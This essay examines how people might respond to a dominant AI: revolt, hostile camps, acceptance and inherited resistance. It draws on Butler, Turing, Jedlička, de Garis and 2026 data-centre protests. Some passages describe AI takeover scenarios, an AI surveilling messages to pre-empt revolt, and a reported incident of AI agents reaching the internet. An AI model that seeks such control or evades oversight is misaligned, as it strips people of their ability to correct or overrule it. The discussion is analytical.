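# How people might respond to a dominant AI: resistance, acceptance and the role of generations

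## What a dominant AI could mean and how people might respond

A dominant AI is an AI system, or a set of them, whose decisions people cannot in practice overrule. Nobody has lived under one, but novelists, computer scientists and social scientists have argued since the 1860s about how people would respond. Some expect people to revolt. Others expect them to fight each other over the machines, or to accept the new order, gratefully or grudgingly, as populations have accepted other powers they did not choose. The response may also depend on when a person was born, because someone who grows up under a dominant AI has no earlier order to compare it with.

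Whether an AI is dominant depends on whether people can overrule it in practice. A government may keep the legal right to switch a system off but be unable to use it if hospitals, food deliveries and wages would stop the same day. A program that sets welfare payments is not dominant so long as a minister can reverse its decisions and sometimes does. An algocracy is a government in which algorithms make or heavily constrain public decisions. It becomes rule by a dominant AI only when nobody can reverse those decisions any more.

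### Four situations

People who disagree about the human response often have different situations in mind, and the situations call for different predictions.

In the simplest case, an AI rules openly. It issues orders that everyone knows come from it, and police or machines enforce them. Opposition would form more easily because people would know what to blame and when its rule began. Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to restore a freedom that one feels is being taken away. Reactance should be strongest under an open ruler, because people can see it taking their freedoms away.

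AI could also come to run the economy and the state while people nominally govern. Parliament would still vote and ministers would still sign, but AI systems would write the bills and the forecasts, and no official would have the time or skill to check them. This could happen through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI is adopted piece by piece, without any seizure of power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, reviews several such accounts and objects to their shared assumption that society goes along without meaningful opposition. Even if the objection holds, opponents would find it harder to identify a target than under open AI rule. There would be no decree to defy and no day of takeover, and the people in office would look much as they did before, so an angry public might well vote out a minister without removing the AI systems.

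A few people might instead rule through AI. The AI would not be dominant over its owners, who could overrule it, but everyone else would face decisions they could not change. Human rulers can gain legitimacy, the belief among the governed that a ruler is entitled to be obeyed, from familiar sources such as an election or a victory in war. They also grow old and fall out with each other, so their subjects can wait for their rule to weaken or end. But AI would reduce their subjects' leverage, the power people have over a ruler who needs their work, taxes, obedience or military service. A dictator with automated factories and police would need fewer workers and soldiers.

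Finally, AI might be better than people at most tasks but hold no authority. This is not dominance by the definition above, but it matters because present-day attitudes to AI have formed in conditions much closer to this than to AI rule. People in this situation stand to lose work, income and standing, but they can still vote, strike and pass laws, and they may win. A protest against AI under these conditions is weak evidence that people would revolt against an AI in power, because the protesters face much smaller risks and are much more likely to succeed.

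### What people might do, and when

Resistance ranges from armed revolt and sabotage to slow work and small evasions. Civil resistance, or organised unarmed opposition such as strikes, boycotts and mass protest, falls between these extremes.

People might also divide into camps and fight each other. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis based a forecast of war on such a split.

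Acceptance can mean approving of the ruler or merely acquiescing, which is going along with a power without approving of it. An observer could not ordinarily tell the two apart, since both kinds of subject obey. The difference would show when the ruler faltered, because people who had only acquiesced would have no reason to defend it.

Lastly, some people might withdraw from the system and live without its services. That works only if the ruler leaves them alone and they have the land and skills to support themselves.

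A large population would probably show all of these responses at once, so the prediction that "people will resist" gives almost no information unless it specifies how many, how hard and for how long.

How people can respond also depends on whether the AI's dominance is secure yet. Before it is, people can refuse to build a system, ban it or shut it down, and their response helps determine whether a dominant AI ever exists. Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to an expected AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect the technology, possibly before the breakthrough happens or instead of it. Once dominance is secure, people by definition cannot overrule the AI, but they can look for leverage they still have, try to persuade the AI, or wait. People who insist that nobody would stand for AI rule and people who call resistance hopeless could both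 be right, because they may be thinking of different periods. Resistance is easier early on, when the harm is a forecast that many people do not believe, and harder by the time everybody can see the harm.

### Two meanings of generational resistance

"Generational resistance" can mean opposition led by one cohort, a group of people born in the same span of years. Young people might object more than others because AI has taken the jobs they hoped to start in, or older people might because they remember governing themselves.

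The phrase can also mean opposition that parents hand down to their children over a long period. Either kind can exist without the other. If only older people object, their opposition will fade through cohort replacement, without anyone changing their mind. Cohort replacement is the change in a population's average opinion as older people die and younger people with other views come of age. Inherited opposition outlasts the people who started it, but it needs a means of transmission, such as families, churches, schools or a banned language.

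A single poll broken down by age can reveal a gap between the young and the old, but it cannot show whether the young will keep their views as they age. Only records that span several generations can show whether children took up their parents' cause.

### Butler's two predictions

The rival predictions are older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". Samuel Butler, an Englishman then living in the back country of Canterbury Province, wrote it less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

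Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life beside plants and animals. People keep and improve the useful machines, which does for machines what natural selection does for living things. Since machines improve far faster than animals do, Butler concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that in time man will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". People on the whole treat their animals kindly because they depend on them, and Butler expects machines to treat people kindly for the same reason, since they will need people to build, feed and repair them. He thinks humanity will probably be better off under their "beneficent rule" than in its wild state. But he mentions, almost in passing, that this dependence will last only until machines can reproduce without human help.

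The letter then changes direction, and Butler calls for every machine to be destroyed, without exception: "War to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them." If people reply that this is impossible, he argues, that proves the mischief is already done and that they are not merely enslaved but "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". This acquiescence is also the reason that the resistance he calls for may never happen.

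Much of this is comedy, as when Butler looks forward to the courtship of steam engines. But he kept working on the idea. In the preface to the revised edition of his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he recalls that he rewrote the letter for a London paper in 1865, then rewrote and enlarged it again for the book.

The narrator of *Erewhon* finds a remote country that destroyed its advanced machines some five hundred years earlier, after a scholar published a treatise against them, *The Book of the Machines*. The scholar fears the speed at which machines are improving, rather than any existing machine, and wants that progress "checked while we can still check it". He admits that the population has grown by relying on steam, and that suddenly taking it away would bring "a general break-up and time of anarchy such as has never been known". He thinks people should accept this anyway, because otherwise their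 own creations will gradually supersede them.

He also sets out his opponents' argument, and his version remains one of the best short cases for expecting acceptance. On this view, most people will go along with any arrangement that brings them "better food and clothing at a cheaper rate", and they will get used to it. The change will be too gradual to shock anyone's sense of dignity: "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches". Desires will never clash sharply enough to start a fight, and no one need worry about human happiness so long as man remains "in any way profitable to the machines". That condition depends on people having leverage, and it is the weakest point in the argument, because the same progress that makes machines powerful may end their need for people.

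The scholar does not dispute that point. He answers that he is horrified by the thought of his race being surpassed, and he expects enough of his countrymen to feel the same. The dispute is therefore partly about whether comfort outweighs pride for most people.

In the novel pride wins, at terrible cost. "Machinists" and "anti-machinists" fight a civil war for many years and, by report, half the population dies. The anti-machinists use every known improvement in weaponry and invent new weapons as they go. After their victory they stamp out the opposition and abolish all inventions of the previous 271 years, a figure they reach after long wrangling over whether to spare a type of mangle that washerwomen liked. (Frank Herbert later named the "Butlerian Jihad" in *Dune*, a crusade against thinking machines that Sci Phi Journal dates from the novel's glossary at 93 years, after Butler.)

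The violence in *Erewhon* is between people, over a danger that most of them know from a book, before any machine has become dominant. No machine governs anyone or fights on its own account, so this is an early case of the division into camps described above rather than a revolt against a ruling machine.

Some three centuries after the war, "all passion upon the subject had cooled down", and scholars dig up and study old machines much as English antiquarians study Druid monuments, with no thought of using them. People have grown used to living without machines through the same power of custom that was supposed to reconcile them to the machines. If Butler is right about custom, it favours whichever side wins first. The novel supplies only hypotheses, not evidence for them, because a satirist can arrange any outcome he likes.

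### Turing on who would object

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, loved *Erewhon* as a young man. Around 1951 he gave a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester called *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*. Near the end he asked his listeners to suppose that intelligent machines are possible and consider what would follow from building them.

Turing expects "great opposition" to such machines, partly on religious grounds, as in Galileo's time, and partly from "the intellectuals who were afraid of being put out of a job". He thinks the intellectuals are probably mistaken about their jobs, because there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines meant. But he also expects that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he concludes,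 "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Turing had already made the point about intellectuals in a 1948 report, where he discussed people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power and observed that intellectuals "have more to lose". Butler's scholar, by contrast, counts on a feeling shared across the whole country. If Turing is right, people whose income and self-respect depend on thinking should resist first and most loudly, while others take the news more calmly. Jedlička notes that the workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled professionals, and suggests that they may be better placed to organise than the workers whom earlier machines displaced. That fits Turing's guess about who would object, though skilled people could object simply because AI reaches their jobs first.

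In a BBC talk of May 1951, Turing considered the case in which machines are superior but people keep control. Even if we could hold them in a subservient position, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". The only injury in this case is to pride. Historians still disagree about how far he was teasing his audience. Either way, he describes opposition to building the machines. He does not say in the lecture what people would do after the machines took control, but his point that the machines would not die bears on inherited resistance. A ruler that does not die never faces a succession crisis, and human opponents could not hope to outlive it, so their cause would have to pass from parents to children or disappear.

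### How anyone can study the question

With no case to observe, researchers work from precedent, surveys, experiments and theory.

Historical precedents show how people with real stakes responded to earlier machines and to stronger foreign powers, in some cases over centuries. The comparison with AI is limited because the rulers were human. They needed their subjects for something, usually labour or taxes, and they could be defeated in war or lose interest. Jedlička, who draws on English machine breaking and the printing press, calls such analogies "mainly heuristic", meaning they help identify patterns but don't guarantee a repeat.

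Surveys can reach many people and allow comparison between age groups and countries. But respondents answer with the AI they know in mind, and they can say they would resist or accept a dominant AI without having to act on it. Surveys also can't include people born under a dominant AI, whose views would matter most.

Experimenters can go further and observe what people do. Jedlička describes a study by Nozawa and colleagues (2026), who placed robots designed for touch and warmth in children's homes. The robots could not speak, yet within days the children had bonded with them and turned to them for security when separated from their mothers. This result provides little evidence about obedience, and the study covered only a tiny part of a childhood. Experiments on AI authority are also limited because the stakes are small, the sessions are short and participants can leave.

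That leaves theory, which means reasoning from incentives and known psychological and political mechanisms to a situation nobody has seen. Its main weakness is that these mechanisms can lead to opposite outcomes. A child partly raised by AI might grow up to defend it as one of the family, or to resent it as a parent who never lets go. Jedlička considers both plausible and does not claim to know which would prevail. Jedlička adds that revolutions, coups and wars have often surprised even the people directly involved, so a theorist who identifies the right mechanism could still be wrong by decades about when it takes hold.

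## The view that people will resist

Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to resist, and criticizes two forecasts for leaving this out. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) expects moderate harms such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs to accumulate until society collapses, and compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) expect gradual disempowerment across the economy, culture and the state. Both forecasts include many feedback loops, but all the loops make things worse, and neither forecast has people getting angry enough to change the outcome.

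Jedlička thinks this misjudges how societies behave, because harm can also provoke people into acting against its cause, which slows or reverses the process. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolution but assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold it back. They may well be right about a state that already has such an apparatus. Jedlička's argument is strongest for the years before then, when police officers, soldiers and voters can still refuse.

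### From a threat to a movement

People respond to what they think is happening, whether or not they are right. Sociologists call this the Thomas theorem, after W. I. and Dorothy Thomas. A standard example is the bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Jedlička applies the theorem to layoffs, arguing that whom the public blames matters more than whether AI really caused the layoffs. Resistance could therefore start before AI has done much damage, or not start even after AI has done a great deal, if people blame bad managers or bad luck.

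People need a motive to act on their belief that something is wrong, and Jedlička thinks it comes from reactance, the urge to restore a threatened freedom. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a theory of reactance in 1966. Jedlička expects this reaction from people whose AI systems watch them, restrict them or tell them what to do, particularly if the systems have taken on a role like a carer's.

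This step is the weakest one if people lose control too slowly to notice, as in the case for acceptance in Butler's *Erewhon*. People who never had the freedom may not miss it. Jedlička also grants that some people will come to prefer the company of AI to other people's.

People's anger changes nothing until somebody organises it. Sociologists use the word "framing" to mean telling people who they are, who has wronged them and what they should demand. Jedlička's example is Marxism. Marx predicted conflict between workers and capitalists, his followers turned the prediction into a programme, and his opponents organised against them, so his theory changed society. A movement also needs money, members and a political opening. Jedlička argues that an ideology with these can spread quickly even while the grievance behind it grows only steadily. The Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England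 in the 1810s, are the obvious precedent for organised anger at machines.

Even on this view, resistance would vary by country. Jedlička expects the European Union's social insurance and labour protections to soften the shock of job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party to tightly control both the technology and what people hear about it. A dominant AI could therefore take hold first where opposition was weakest.

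### Social singularity

The technological singularity is the hypothetical moment when AI progress goes beyond human understanding or control. In most accounts, social upheaval comes with the breakthrough or after it. Jedlička uses the idea of a "social singularity" to separate the two, so that the upheaval can come first. If people believe a prediction that superhuman AI is about to arrive, they might stop it from arriving and so make the prediction false.

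A reaction qualifies only if it gains enough influence over institutions to redirect the technology, so ordinary protest or a delay while regulators catch up is not enough by itself. Jedlička thinks AI is unusually likely to provoke such a reaction because its promoters and critics both describe it in nearly religious terms, as the end of scarcity or the end of humanity. People can get worked up over a prospect like that without having seen a product that comes close to it.

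An upheaval could also go badly for those who start it. A government may crush the revolt and come out stronger, which could delay change for decades, or a counter-revolution may turn on the people who want to restrain AI. Jedlička also allows that the public may ignore the warnings and the technology may arrive anyway. The idea is compatible with nearly every outcome. Jedlička does not offer it as a complete predictive model and gives no measure of how much redirection is enough. But it does challenge any forecast in which nobody reacts until the machines are already in charge.

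### Why revolt can come without warning

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of crowds that shows how little it can take to start a revolt. Suppose 100 people are in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

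If a single threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to join a lone rioter, so the other 99 stand and watch. The crowd that riots and the crowd that doesn't are almost identical. Their average thresholds are 49.5 and 49.51, a difference that no survey would detect.

Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r of the crowd is acting now, a share F(r) will act next, and the crowd settles where r = F(r). Small changes in the spread of thresholds can move that point a long way. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the riot stops at about 4 people. If it is 13, practically everyone joins. The average threshold is the same in both crowds, but the second has a few more people who will riot when hardly anyone else is.

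In a 1989 paper, the economist Timur Kuran used hidden opinions to explain unexpected revolutions. People who dislike their government keep quiet as long as the opposition looks weak, because speaking up is dangerous. The government therefore looks secure, even to people who hate it. Then some minor event makes the opposition look slightly bigger. A few more people judge it safe to speak, which makes it safer for the next few, and the government's apparent support collapses. Afterwards people air the grievances they had been hiding, which makes the revolution look inevitable in hindsight.

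Jedlička cites both writers to argue that life could go on for a long time much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, until unrest began "out of the blue". That is possible, but the models explain why a revolt would surprise us without showing that one is likely. Granovetter's model includes his second crowd as much as his first, and in the second, 99 people who were nearly ready to riot never do.

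A ruling AI might be harder to surprise than human rulers, who misjudge their subjects partly because they cannot know what people say in private. An AI that read everyone's messages could estimate each person's threshold for joining a revolt and stop the one person willing to go first. Jedlička similarly suggests in a footnote that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee such upheavals, or even set them off itself.

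### Organised opposition so far

The best-documented resistance to AI at present is in the United States, where residents are trying to keep out the data centres that companies need to train and run AI systems. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, reports in *Q1 2026* (2026) that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state with a statewide ban.

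The next quarter was quieter. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), the researchers counted 45 projects worth $68 billion from April to June, which was still more than half of the large developments they began tracking in that period. The number of opposition groups had doubled to 833 in the first quarter, according to Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026), but rose only to 843 in the second, with groups in every state except Hawaii.

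The newest figures are from the climate company Relae, which counts only cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Relae puts the lost investment at $64 billion. Local governments formally refused seven of the projects, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five. Because Relae leaves out delayed projects, its total does not show whether opposition rose or fell after June.

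Some places are acting before anyone proposes a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that officials in Independence County, Arkansas, did so by adopting a moratorium that lasts through 2031. They cited the local water supply.

In the midterm elections of November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion site, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

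Democrats who had campaigned against the data-centre build-out won the governor's races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia in November. In September, Data Center Watch had found only limited evidence that the issue decides elections. The results make that judgement look cautious, but they cannot settle the question. The Republican governor who lost in Texas had halted data-centre permits six weeks before the election, so voters there were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of the industry.

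The opposition extends beyond the United States. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), Sasha Luccioni, of the Sustainable AI Group in Canada, and Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, mention construction halts in Thailand and in Hamilton, Ontario, and protests in India, Britain and France. They also report that activists in Amsterdam threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction.

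Workers have resisted AI through their unions. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that limits how studios may use it in writing. A photograph in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) shows New York Times union members rallying outside the newspaper's building on 20 May 2026 for stronger AI protections as well as pay, health care and hybrid work. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts that AI could not yet write well enough. Workers have a reason to strike early, because they lose that leverage as AI gets better at their jobs.

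The campaigns most relevant to a dominant AI are those to pause or stop AI development, and they have been small. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. Jedlička also mentions hunger strikes and attempts at data poisoning, in which saboteurs corrupt the material AI systems learn from. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that by the autumn of 2026 even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted the idea, citing competition with China.

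Most American adults share the worry about speed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

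In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. That could help an organiser, since worried people are easier to recruit when no party speaks for them. But respondents were saying what they want a working government to do, and the pollsters did not ask what they would do themselves if the government could no longer do it.

### Disliking AI and using it anyway

Many people who say they dislike AI still use it. If dislike does not stop them from using it, it seems unlikely to make them protest against a power that could punish them. The scholar in Butler's *Erewhon* faced much the same objection.

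Even very hostile groups contain some of these reluctant users. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study of visual artists in which 99% disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all, so at least 14% disliked it without refusing it completely. Artists have unusually strong reasons to refuse, so the gap between opinion and behaviour is presumably wider among other people.

However, using AI is a poor sign of consent to it. Some employers track how much their staff use AI and penalise those who use too little, and some video game artists report that their companies force them to use it. An adoption survey would count all of these people as users, although they may only be acquiescing.

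Defenders of the resistance view can add that revolts often follow years of outward compliance. In May 1989 East German officials announced that 98.85% of voters had backed the official list in local elections. They had rigged the count, but most citizens had also voted as the state expected. Six months later crowds crossed the Berlin Wall. Kuran later applied his theory to the Eastern European revolutions of that year, in which people's past obedience had been a poor guide to what they would do once they no longer had to obey.

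The reply shows that compliance does not rule out revolt, but many populations have complied for generations without ever revolting, and these cases are easy to overlook because no dramatic event marks them. Kuran's mechanism is also hard to apply to AI today because it depends on people hiding their opinions. Americans freely tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, so no hidden majority is waiting for a signal. If people keep using something they openly distrust, the likelier explanation is that it is useful or that their job requires it. Hidden opinion would matter much more under a dominant AI that punished dissent.

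### Protest against companies and revolt against a ruler

The data-centre campaigns are real evidence against the forecast that society will just look on. People organised in 49 states, won votes and stopped expensive projects, and in some places they acted only on what they expected to happen. The campaigns are much weaker evidence about whether people would revolt against a ruling AI.

People who vote against data centers may not be objecting to AI itself. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, names electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure as the voters' concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses utility bills and pollution. A voter who objects to a higher electricity bill may not mind an AI system that runs on another grid, and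 might welcome a dominant AI that lowered the bill. Of these concerns, the desire for local control is the most likely to make people resist a dominant AI, because such an AI would take that control away from everyone.

These campaigns also carry less risk than resisting a dominant AI might. Nobody in Piqua faced prison for voting to recall the mayor, and the vote worked. The campaigns rely on ballots, permits and zoning boards, which can stop a company but not a dominant AI. People who have lost their legal means of objecting sometimes turn to dangerous ones, so the campaigns don't show whether their supporters would go further.

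Data centres are also a convenient target because they are large, stay in one place and need planning permission. Blocking one may only lead the company to build it elsewhere. Bousquin (2026) reports in *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* that in October 2026 the largest cloud companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects despite state restrictions. However, Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. If all of them did so, and the companies found nowhere else to build, the opposition would start to look like Jedlička's social singularity. For now, its clearest effect is on where companies build and how quickly.

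Luccioni and LaCroix object that public panic about AI partly serves the companies that make it. They begin with the term "AI", which covers chatbots, climate models and imagined superintelligences. People slide between these meanings without noticing, and come to fear a single autonomous creature that does not exist. In a classic moral panic, authorities and newspapers stir up alarm about a marginal group, such as drug users, whereas much of the alarm about AI comes from the heads of the companies that make it. Warning that a product could destroy civilisation also advertises its power, and can help to justify both more investment and licensing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

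On this argument, protesters who rage at "AI" repeat the sales pitch and divert attention from the owners. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents developed by OpenAI got onto the internet to examine datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They complain that talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failure sound like a quirk of machine behaviour.

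The argument fits some kinds of opposition better than others. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves describe data-centre moratoria, strikes and copyright lawsuits as a direct reaction to material harms, and a developer gets no obvious benefit from a cancelled project. Their evidence linking alarm to company interests consists largely of executives' statements, headlines and the incentives behind them. This evidence shows how alarm could benefit the companies, but not how much of the public's worry came from them. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it.

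The objection does weaken the argument that fear leads to resistance. Frightened people may demand safer AI from the same companies that frightened them, and so become more dependent on those companies. A poll showing widespread fear is therefore compatible with either dependence or revolt. But the objection is much weaker once an AI is dominant, because people who blamed the AI would be blaming something that did hold power over them, and it might no longer have an owner for them to overlook.

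## The view that people will divide into hostile camps

Residents who block data centres oppose companies and officials, but some writers expect a worse conflict, in which people who want AI and people who want to stop it come to see each other as the enemy. Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* includes such a civil war. In *The Artilect War* (2008), Hugo de Garis seriously predicts that a quarrel over whether to build superhuman machines will dominate this century's politics and end in a war that kills billions of people. At the time, he was directing a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China.

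### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis calls the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and estimates their power from processing speed. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 10^4 connections that signal at most 10 times a second, for a total of at most about 10^16 signals a second. A handheld computer that stored one bit on every atom could perform about 10^40 operations a second, a trillion trillion times as many. De Garis accepts that speed alone is not intelligence and expects neuroscience to supply what else is needed.

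Cosmists, named after the cosmos, want to build artilects. Their motive is close to religious, since a human life looks tiny beside a universe billions of years old, and creating a higher form of being would give humanity a part in something larger. People who don't share this faith would also help them. Once artificial brains are the world's largest industry, so many fortunes will depend on them that the industry will be hard to stop, and neither the Chinese nor the American military can risk letting the other get ahead.

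Terrans, named after the Earth, fear that artilects will come to regard people as pests. Engineers would evolve these machines rather than design them in detail, so nobody could predict how the machines would behave. Terrans also resent the Cosmists for risking everyone's lives.

Cyborgs would add artificial parts to their own brains until they became artilects themselves. Some of them hope this would end the quarrel, because nobody would be left behind. De Garis expects it to worsen the quarrel, since Terrans would see little difference between advanced Cyborgs and artilects, and would be alarmed to meet more of them every year.

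### From a debate to a war

In de Garis's scenario, the escalation starts as household robots improve and their owners begin to ask whether robots will overtake people and whether anyone should set a limit. The argument spreads from engineers to voters, and political parties form around the three positions. As alarm turns to panic, opponents assassinate the heads of AI companies and sabotage robot factories, which makes the Cosmists more determined. Eventually the Terrans seize the world government that de Garis expects to exist by mid-century and begin a purge. The Cosmists, who have been following the Terrans' arguments and arming themselves, fight back.

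The Terrans strike first because they can win only while their opponents are human. Once artilects exist, they could easily defeat any human army, so Terrans who wait for proof of the danger will be too late to win. Political scientists call a war started for this kind of reason preventive. The side that is growing stronger can sometimes avoid such a war by promising restraint, but Cosmists could hardly make a convincing promise on behalf of machines cleverer than themselves.

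De Garis's Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the lives of billions. Suppose a strike would kill 5 million people and extermination would kill 8 billion. A strike that was sure to work would be expected to save more lives than it took if the chance of extermination were above 1 in 1,600. But de Garis also predicts that the Cosmists will be ready and that the war will kill billions. If it killed 4 billion, the chance of extermination would have to be above one half, even if the Terrans were sure to win. A Terran who believed the whole forecast would therefore have a strong reason not to start the war. The argument works only if the Terrans badly underestimate their opponents, which is plausible, since people who start wars often do.

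The closing window also gives people more reason to hurry than to fight. They can pass a law, sign a treaty or vote out a government. If Terrans made up half the electorate, they would have a fair chance of banning artilects outright. They would turn to force only if they thought the legal routes were blocked or too slow.

### How the forecast has fared

De Garis expected computers to store one bit per atom by about 2020, and engineers are still far from doing so. But the conflict he predicts depends on people believing that machines will overtake them, and many came to believe this without any such computer. The public debate has begun decades before the war, which he expects late in the century.

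Worry about the pace of AI is common among both Democrats and Republicans. So far, the two parties are competing for the same worried voters more than they are splitting the country into opposing camps over AI.

De Garis's evidence for an even division comes from votes at the end of his own talks. He asked audiences to vote yes or no on whether humanity should build "godlike massively intelligent machines" despite the risk that the machines might wipe humanity out, and the result was usually between 40/60 and 60/40. People who choose to attend a lecture on artilects are not representative of humanity, and they had just heard the lecturer's case. De Garis also observes that most of them were "highly ambivalent", which undermines the conclusion that the even split will make the war more bitter. A 50/50 vote could come from an audience in which everyone is torn, or from two equal groups of fanatics,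 and only the latter would be hostile camps. Far more American adults think AI is developing too fast than too slowly, so they are not evenly split over its pace, though someone who wants slower development may still want such machines to be built eventually.

De Garis bases his death toll for the artilect war on a graph of major wars. He gives 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, then extends the curve to "billions". Three wars chosen for their high death tolls can't establish a trend. Including the Taiping Rebellion in China, which by common estimates killed 20 million people or more in the 1850s and 1860s, would flatten the curve considerably, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. Modern weapons could kill billions if such a war happened, but their power isn't evidence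 that it's likely.

The coup is the least plausible step in de Garis's scenario. There is no world government for the Terrans to seize, so they would have to take power in every country able to build artilects. De Garis also puts the defence ministries on the Cosmist side, and never explains how the Terrans would get an army.

### Loyalists and radicals

Jedlička describes a similar division but explains it by economic interest. On this account, people become "AI-loyalists" because they would lose out if the industry stopped growing. Staff at AI companies, the firms that service them and the builders of their infrastructure are all in this position, and together with the industry's owners they would form a bloc with money and political influence. Its members would not need to believe in a cosmic destiny, although an ideology might develop later to justify protecting their interests.

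Affection could also make people loyalists. Someone who grew up with an AI carer, or who relies on a chatbot for company, might campaign for AI systems without making any money from them. "Anti-AI radicals" would be people who had lost work or control over their lives, or who felt reactance against systems that watched and directed them. They would define themselves against the loyalists, who would then be political enemies as well as people who had gained more from AI. Jedlička adds that beyond a certain point polarisation can reinforce itself, particularly if politicians exploit it.

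Jedlička's conflict could start more easily than de Garis's, since it needs no godlike machine, but it should also be easier to settle. A government can compensate people for lost wages or reserve some jobs for humans, whereas no payment would satisfy a Terran who expects to be exterminated. Jedlička expects hostile blocs to emerge only where governments fail to take such measures.

People's interests don't divide them neatly into camps, however. A translator who has lost work to AI may confide in a chatbot every evening, and an engineer who earns a living from AI may be frightened of it. By the autumn of 2026, even the heads of the leading laboratories, who might be expected to form the core of a pro-AI camp, were calling for a slowdown. Such conflicting pressures usually soften conflict, because fewer people have every reason to take one side.

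Jedlička's discussion of the printing press suggests that AI could instead worsen an existing quarrel, between classes or between countries, without becoming the thing people fight about. The press helped spread the ideas of the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the religious wars that followed, but Europeans fought over religion rather than printing, and both sides printed pamphlets.

Loyalists could matter even more once an AI was dominant. Conquerors have often relied on local allies, and an AI with millions of sincere human supporters would need less force.

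### Attacks on the people behind AI

De Garis predicted assassinations of AI executives, and prosecutors say one man has attempted one. Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and set a gate alight. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and carried a document urging others to attack AI executives and investors and to join his movement. He had also written about "our impending extinction", according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). If the allegations are true, he reasoned much like de Garis's Terrans.

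He faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, and state charges that include two counts of attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer told the Associated Press (2026) in May that he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, and attributed his actions to a mental health crisis. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf, in case he had had help. In July, the lawyer said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). No court had yet ruled on whether the allegations were true.

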